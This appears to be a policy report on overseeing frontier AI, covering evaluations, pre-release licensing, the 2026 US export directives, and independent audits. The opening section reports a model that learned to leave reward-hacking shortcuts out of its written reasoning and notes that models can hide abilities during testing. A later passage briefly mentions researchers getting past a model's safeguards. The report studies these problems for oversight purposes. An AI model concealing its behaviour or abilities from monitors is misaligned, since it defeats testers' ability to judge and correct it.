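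Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it did something, but the reasoning can leave out what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

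Testers therefore need to compare what a model writes with what it does, using records of the files it opened and the commands it ran. They also need to know how the developer trained the model, since training can teach it to leave things out of what it writes. A tester with only the finished model could not learn of a mistake like Google's unless the company disclosed it.

These problems mostly affect results that suggest a model is safe. A model can hide an ability during testing, but if it breaks into a practice network, it clearly has the ability to do so. Evaluations are therefore better at showing that a model needs safeguards than that it doesn't.

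### Results that outsiders cannot check

Companies often publish safety conclusions without the material others would need to test them. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that this reverses normal scientific practice, because the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite an index of AI developers' openness, in which the average score in 2025 was 40 out of 100. No major developer adequately reported how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a model's test score comes from memorization.

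Vishwarupe and colleagues chose Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as their main example because Anthropic had disclosed more than was usual. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI was one of two outside bodies that evaluated the model independently. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the assessment and relied heavily on internal methods, so other researchers couldn't repeat the work.

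Some secrecy is necessary. If Scale published the DualChem questions, developers could train models on them and the test would soon be worthless. Publishing a method for getting weapons advice out of a model would be worse. The paper's solution is to match the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can check:

- If publication is safe, researchers release the questions, code and scoring rules.
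- If it isn't, a confidential panel checks the material.
- If even a panel can't see it, researchers may describe the result but may not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The proposal covers papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, so it would not bind a company that publishes its claims on its own website. A regulator could apply the same principle more widely by refusing to count any test result that neither the public nor an independent panel can check.

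### Whether to make testing compulsory

In the US, the most prominent call for compulsory testing comes from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her plan, published on 7 October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, would set standards for frontier models. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. An aide suggested that the government should test whether models can help with biological and nuclear weapons, since this takes national security expertise. Private testers might check whether models deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

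Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so the plan is a clear move towards mandatory testing. Continuous testing could also catch problems that appear after release. But the plan has no legislative text, and its enforcement is still undecided. It would also need far more money than CAISI's $10 million a year. If a law required CAISI to test every frontier model on that budget, the tests would be superficial or the queue would be long.

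The White House has preferred voluntary measures. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", ABC News reports, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before their commercial release. She compared such reviews to safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter, and wanted them to cover open-weight models too. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test models. He said that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

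Reynolds argues that a British law can't control how American and Chinese companies develop their models. If Britain acted alone, developers might keep their newest models out of the country, and Britain would then lack the tools it needs to defend itself against AI-assisted attacks. Constantin adds that officials fear AISI could lose its current early access if a new regulator were created. Companies may indeed speak more freely to a research institute than to a body that can punish them.

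Meta set some precedent for companies staying away in 2024, when it withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation there. The British economy is only about a fifth the size of the EU's, so a company would lose less by leaving Britain.

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries already do this for imported cars and medicines without controlling the foreign factories that make them. The events of September strengthen Byrne's case, because AISI lost its access when Britain had no such law. They also show the limits of a British law, since a company would probably obey Washington if London told it to share a model and Washington told it not to.

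The danger Reynolds describes depends on what the law would require. A rule that kept every model off the British market until AISI had approved it would give companies a strong reason to launch elsewhere first. A duty to give AISI access at launch, with sales continuing while it tested, would burden them much less, especially as many already share their models voluntarily. But AISI might find a danger only after people had begun using the model. Neither rule would do much about a foreign open-weight model.

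The government could still change its mind. In September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government hopes to agree common safeguards, including independent verification, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to Business Quarter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before those talks end. An international agreement would largely answer Reynolds's objection, because a company couldn't avoid the tests by leaving one country. But frontier developers may release several more generations of models before the talks produce an agreement.

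## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A developer that needs a licence must persuade the authority that its model is safe enough, and if the authority says nothing, the model stays off the market. Without licensing, a developer can release the model unless someone with the power to block the release shows that the model is dangerous.

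The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for frontier models. Since tests rarely prove that a model is safe, an authority that insisted on proof would refuse almost every model. In practice it would have to accept weaker evidence, such as good results on an agreed set of tests, and the licence would be only as reliable as those tests.

### What an authority can license

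| Subject of the licence | What the authority checks | Example outside AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Security, staff, past conduct | Banks | A well-run company can still build a dangerous model |
| Training run | Size of the run, security of the computers, plans for testing | Building a nuclear reactor | Nobody can test the model yet |
| Model | Test results and safeguards | A new type of aircraft | Later changes may undo the findings |
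| Use | Performance at one task | Medical devices | Misses dangers outside the approved use |

Licences for data centres, training and deployment can be combined. In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith warns that requiring a licence only for deployment would be too late if a rival country had already stolen the model from a badly secured data centre.

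In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised the White House to select developers for review rather than individual models. It argued that a system's abilities now depend on the software and computing power around a model as well as on the model itself. Reviewing developers also avoids arguments about whether each update counts as a new model. But it can't replace testing the models, because even a careful developer may not know what its models can do.

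### How the US licenses AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has licensed AI for particular medical uses since the 1990s. By July 2025 its public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for reading medical images. An application goes through four steps:

1. The company states the device's intended use, including what it does, for which patients, and who will operate it.
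2. The intended use and the risk to patients determine the route. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk takes a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, with direct evidence that they are safe and effective.
3. The company submits its test results and proposed labelling. For a 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.
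4. The FDA clears the device or refuses it. The company can't sell the device until it has an answer.

In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where the device caught about 87% of cases that were more than mild. No similar device existed, so the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo route. Two years later, the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, by comparing it with IDx-DR.

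Software changes after it goes on sale, and a company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for a program that its maker retrains every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one, and what results the tests must show. A maker of eye software might plan to retrain it for a new camera and promise to release the update only if it still catches at least 85% of cases. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the company can then make those changes without asking again. It can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use.

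### The evidence behind the clearances

Regulators can approve AI products without strong evidence. Wu, Wu, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, examined 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the companies relied only on retrospective studies, which run the software on old records instead of following new patients. None of the 54 devices the researchers considered high-risk had a prospective study. The researchers also trained their own software to detect collapsed lungs and found that it did worse on patients from other hospitals, a problem that a study at one hospital would miss.

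Later studies found similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices. Almost half didn't give the study design, and 95% didn't describe the patients' demographics. Only six devices had results from a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain, but doctors choosing a device have little other information.

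*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical testing were more likely to be recalled. Still, about 94% of the devices had no recall, and most recalls don't involve an injury. The FDA's system seems tolerable for software that assists a doctor. It would be a poor model where a single failure could cause irreversible harm, because showing that a new product resembles an old one provides little evidence about abilities the old one lacked.

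FDA reviewers also depend on a stated intended use to decide which patients and errors to study. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses, and the people most likely to cause a catastrophe with it wouldn't keep to one.

### Drugs, reactors and China's filing system

Drug approval demands more evidence than most device clearances, normally including controlled trials that show a benefit. A company may begin human trials 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA objects, but it may not sell the drug until the FDA approves it. AI regulators could copy this by letting developers start limited trials after a short wait, while requiring explicit permission for general release. However, developers keep changing their models, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same after approval.

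Nuclear licensing shows how slow approval can become. The US traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, much like requiring separate licences to train and deploy an AI model. NuScale applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, after spending more than $500 million by its own account. A reactor may run for 60 years, so its owner can recover from a six-year wait, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 as its leading model eight weeks after the public launch.

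China generally requires companies to complete what it calls a filing before they launch a covered generative AI service to the public. A company tests its service and submits the results to the provincial internet regulator, which passes them to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. If the regulators accept the filing, the company receives a number that it must display. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds an app on a model that has already completed the filing goes through a simpler registration with local officials.

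A technical standard from February 2024, which China later developed into a national standard, sets pass marks. The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate ones. The 5% limit sensibly prevents a service from passing by refusing everything.

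These rules are clearer than anything the US government published in 2026. But the listed risks begin with violations of "core socialist values", so a company can fail for letting its chatbot criticise the state. Clear criteria help companies comply, but they don't make the rules' purpose legitimate. The tests also focus on a service's output to users, so a model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass them all.

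### How the US took control of releases in 2026

The United States has no law that licenses frontier models, but its government restricted two companies' releases in June 2026 after a developer warned about what its model could do. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public in April because of the cyber risks. Anthropic and OpenAI then worked with government agencies to decide who should have access to their new cyber models.

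President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days.

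Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it next. The order contains no step at which an official approves or refuses a release, and it says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives companies no new rights enforceable in court.

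Ten days later, on 12 June, a Commerce Department directive forced two Anthropic models off the market. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

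The directive did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, but still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had needed a licence to export them for 18 days. In the letter ending the controls, the government stated that a licence was "no longer required" for exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

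Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to around 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI had judged the model to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but objected to making such a process the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI went ahead the next day.

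The White House finished the order's voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August but kept it secret. Officials went through it with companies on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among them, citing people familiar with the meeting. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

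### The security argument

The administration had a serious reason to act. Reuters obtained the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the restrictions on Anthropic. According to its account, summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If defenders get such a model a few weeks before attackers, they can use it to find and repair flaws in banks, hospitals and power grids. The preview of GPT-5.6 and the order's "trusted partners" both follow this logic.

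Some secrecy also makes sense, for the same reasons that testers keep their questions and attack methods private. But those reasons don't explain why the public can't know which models need review, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

It is hard to judge from outside whether Fable 5 was dangerous enough to withdraw. Anthropic's explanation is detailed, but the company had a product to defend, and the government has published no evidence of its own. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for withdrawing the model was weak. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

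### How de facto licensing measures up

| Criterion | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | No published limit |
| Coverage | The order's test covers hacking but not biological weapons or loss of control |
| Access to information | Up to 30 days with a model, if the developer agrees |
| Independence | Officials don't profit from a release, but the White House takes part directly |
| Power to act | Strong: Anthropic withdrew a model with hundreds of millions of users |
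| Speed | Strong: the directive came three days after release |
| Skilled staff | The NSA has cyber expertise; CAISI has a small budget |
| Proportionate cost | No published estimate of the harm prevented |
| Limits on the overseer | No published criteria or route of appeal |

Coverage may be weaker still. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models. That spares small developers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release if it turns out to be dangerous.

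The lack of published standards is the most damaging fault for companies. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The nearest thing to a public standard was Lutnick's comment, quoted by Fortune (2026), that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. A company can't design a model to meet that standard. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the secrecy also makes a voluntary system less voluntary, because the test is classified and a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by taking part.

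The legal basis is doubtful too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Lutnick probably relied on a 2018 export law. It lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this law for sales of chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. A general requirement to get permission before releasing a model would need a statute, and another article in Just Security predicts that courts would quickly block such a requirement without one.

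But courts can only rule on cases that someone brings. Anthropic complied with the directive it received, and OpenAI agreed to a request. A developer that expects to need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue them. Informal licensing can therefore last longer than a formal rule with the same legal weakness.

### Political abuse

Anyone who can hold back a valuable product can demand favours for letting it through. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, imagines officials asking a developer to suppress answers they consider harmful, or to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could name its own party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the opposition. The administration could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor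 in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but under the present arrangement the public might never find out if one happened.

The government's treatment of Anthropic shows why people suspect official motives. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", which limited how military agencies and defence contractors could use its products. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one in September. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

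Just Security notes that when the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic in June, some observers suspected the company was being punished again. The evidence is mixed. The government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later and lifted Anthropic's controls within three weeks, which doesn't fit a campaign against one company. But it sent OpenAI a request before launch, while it sent Anthropic an order after launch. If the government had published its reasons, outsiders could have judged whether this difference was due to the models or to its relationships with the companies.

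### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, argued that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Licensing does this especially well, because a newcomer can't sell without a licence. Some people therefore distrusted the motives of OpenAI's Sam Altman when he asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models.

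The events of 2026 gave large companies several advantages. Executives' objections reportedly helped to delay the order, and its review period shrank from 90 days to 30. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed the framework with selected companies while mostly excluding smaller and open-source developers. The 20 or so companies that received GPT-5.6 early could use it almost two weeks before their competitors. None of this proves that officials meant to favour anyone. A shorter review may be better policy, and the largest developers build most of the models that need reviewing.

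A captured licensing authority may also be too lenient. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the flight-control software involved. The approval had reassured airlines and passengers without providing the independent check they expected.

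Supporters of licensing can reply that every form of oversight is open to capture, and that a licence limited to frontier models would affect few start-ups. This reply holds only while the computing threshold for needing a licence stays high. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more developers each year, and companies that already have licences will have little reason to ask for a higher one.

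### Irreversible harm and delay

The best argument for licensing is that some mistakes can't be undone, so an authority needs to be able to stop a release before it happens. Even while protesting against the June directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

This argument for approval before release is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones, which a developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. Even for hosted models, withdrawal doesn't undo harm users have already done. The reported exemption for cheaper open models is backwards, because open models need approval more than hosted ones do, unless they are too weak to do serious harm.

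But approval takes time. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that this could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals. The effect depends on the length of the review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the public launch of GPT-5.6. A 30-day review would take up more than half of such an interval, and the 90-day review in the May draft would exceed it. If releases continued at that pace, a regulator that took 90 days per model would still be reviewing each one when its developer was ready to replace it. Reviews can overlap with a developer's own preparations, but only if the regulator gets access early, and the model it tests may then differ from the one that customers receive.

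Chinese competition is a weaker objection to licensing if the licence applies to sales, like the terms Byrne wants for AI sold in Britain. American and Chinese companies would then face the same rule in the US market, but not in other markets, and the rule would not cover open-weight models that people download from abroad.

### Conditions for a meaningful licence

Licensing protects the public only if the authority can refuse a licence and sometimes does. The power to refuse must come from a statute, because an official who doubts the legal basis for a refusal will hesitate when a powerful company objects. The statute should list the hazards that can justify a refusal. An official could then refuse to license a model because it helps novices make a pathogen, but not because of the political views in its answers.

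The authority should publish its pass marks and keep the test questions secret. A regulator can state numerical requirements, as China's rules do, and publish a summary of the evidence behind each decision, as the FDA does. The FDA's summaries have gaps, which suggests that the law should specify what each summary must contain. A developer who is refused approval needs written reasons and an appeal to people with clearance to see the secret evidence. The appeal needs to be quick, because a slow one could take longer than the model's commercial life.

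A licence needs rules for later changes to the model, or it will end up covering a version that is no longer in use. The FDA's change plans are a good starting point. A developer could agree in advance which updates it may make and which results would require a new review, such as a large jump in hacking ability. Urgent safety fixes should not have to wait for approval. If Anthropic had been required to wait before training its new filter for Fable 5, the flaw would have stayed open for longer.

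The hardest choice is what should happen when the authority misses its deadline. If a missed deadline always counts as a refusal, an understaffed office can stop the industry without deciding anything. If it counts as approval, a developer can get models released unexamined by submitting more than the office can review. The default could depend on whether the release is reversible. After 30 days without a decision, a developer might be allowed to offer a hosted model to a limited number of customers, with monitoring, while the review continued. Releasing an open-weight model would still require explicit approval, because the weights can't be recalled once they are published.

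## Independent audits

A government without enough examiners can have private auditors do some of the checking. In an audit, an outside party examines a company's systems and practices against stated criteria. An evaluation might show that a model refuses to help with a weapon. An auditor would also check whether the company ran that test before release, who could overrule the result, whether customers get the version the testers saw, and who has access to the weights.

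In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain why testing one model can mislead people about the company behind it. A developer usually runs many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. After the test, small changes to filters or software tools can make a model more dangerous. A product's safeguards also offer little protection if the developer stores the weights carelessly, because a thief can run the stolen model without them.

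### One audit, step by step

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to let nobody use a model, even inside the company, until a safety committee has approved it.

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope in a contract. A narrow audit might cover only the latest public model, while a wide one would include internal models and versions made for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit, since some problems are only discovered then.

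The criteria for an audit can include the company's own promises, the law and good industry practice. If the promises are the only criterion, the audit provides only compliance assurance. Frontier AI has no generally accepted, detailed criteria yet, so two auditors could apply different tests to the same company.

The company then gives the auditor access to models, logs, meeting minutes and staff. It can protect its secrets by having the auditor read the most sensitive material on its premises, as companies planning a merger often do.

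The auditor reruns a sample of the weapons tests and compares the scores with the company's reported scores. The auditor also compares dates. If staff began using a model on 3 March and the committee approved it on 10 March, the company broke its promise, even if the model did well in the tests. Interviews can then reveal whether this was an isolated mistake or a regular practice.

The auditor's opinion states a conclusion, the auditor's confidence in it, and what the auditor couldn't see. A company that withholds records without a good reason should expect the auditor to hold this against it, as a financial auditor would. The company may correct factual errors in a draft but shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusion. Its board, and sometimes a regulator, gets the full report. The public gets a summary, which the auditor should confirm is fair.

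Follow-up matters more for AI than for most products because an auditor's opinion goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing a company's management once or twice a year, its major releases as they happen, and the behaviour of its public systems continuously. A certificate would lapse when something important changed. With only yearly audits, a developer that released models 56 days apart, as OpenAI did in mid-2026, would release about six between audits.

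### What a reader can conclude from an audit

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims.

| Level | Typical work | What it could support | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
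| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of tests through an interface, plus some internal documents | "We found no sign that this model reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Better testers might find more; the company's practice may differ from its paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months with several systems, internal records and staff | "The company's test results are genuine, and it followed its release procedure for this model" | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
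| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, with access to everything | "There were no secret training runs above the agreed size" | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips themselves | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

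A good result at AAL-1 reveals very little about the company as a whole. An AAL-2 audit reveals much more about carelessness, but a company determined to deceive its auditor probably still could. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes the top two levels as out of reach as of January 2026. Among the first AAL-1 audits, it includes a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, carried out by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

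A label such as "independently audited" is of little use unless it includes the level of assurance. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because the public tends to believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less.

A shortage of skilled people limits deeper audits more than money does. A $1 million audit would add about 0.3% to the annual spending of a developer that spends $1 billion on AI over three years. But Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist organisations testing frontier models had only a few hundred full-time staff between them, and developers can hire those people away. AI policy experts also move to developers. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

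### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and one known for leniency may gain others.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

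The researchers took all 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran for two years. The other 240 continued as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
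- In the second year, the fund paid the least accurate quarter of auditors 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Such false readings were 80% less common under the new system, which would bring the figure to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much factories differ). The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator punished them most severely.

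This trial is the best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make audits honest, and that honest audits can change what companies do. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The repeat visits must also have strongly deterred habitual cheats. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, compared with 20% for an auditor who falsifies only one.

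Copying the system for AI would be harder. A chimney's emissions have a true value that a second engineer can measure ten days later, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether a safety committee is independent enough. Rechecks would work best on the parts of an AI audit with definite answers, such as test scores, approval dates and lists of people with access to the weights. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it would also be hard to assign auditors at random without making each auditor depend on one company for much of its income.

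### Boeing's 737 MAX and New York's hiring tools

The factories in Gujarat hired outside auditors, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking of the 737 MAX for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the new flight-control software activated unexpectedly. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House committee that investigated the crashes, four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the agency. In a company survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

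These employees had better access and more expertise than any outside auditor of an AI company is likely to have. They lacked independence, and what they knew didn't reach the regulator. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to this role. An AI law could address the same weakness by requiring auditors to report serious findings directly to the government.

New York City's law on hiring software has largely let employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, employers whose software substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion have had to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women,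 the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the software, though it could still be sued for discrimination.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (about 5%) had published an audit and only 13 had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the rest broke the law, because an employer that considers its software a minor part of the decision doesn't have to publish anything. Enforcement was weak too. In 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 possible violations.

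Laws on frontier AI define coverage by computation and money, which leaves companies less room to exempt themselves. Outsiders would still need a public list of covered developers to notice a missing audit.

### Audit duties in state and federal law

Neither the Illinois audit, which starts in 2028, nor California's verification system is in operation yet. The most detailed federal plan is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026 that had not become law by early December.

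The bill would require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The very largest would also need an "independent verification organization", a government-licensed private body, to judge whether the framework and the company's safety work are good enough. ARI would have government examiners do all the checking at first and bring in private verifiers later.

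| | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | ARI, final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (all above 10²⁶ operations) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| What the private examiner judges | Compliance | Adequacy | Compliance; government judges adequacy |
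| Who chooses the examiner | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies | Developer chooses one for each type of danger, government assigns another |
| How the money flows | Directly from the developer | From the developer, under rules still to be written | From the developer through a fund that the regulator runs |
| Legal protection for the examiner | None | Immunity except for wilful misconduct | Little or none |

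The bill's yearly audit has some sensible safeguards. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and interview staff, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, which was one of the main faults in Gujarat. The bill also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" methods, although the field has barely begun to agree on any. It doesn't specify a level of assurance, so either a few weeks' work or a much deeper investigation might satisfy it.

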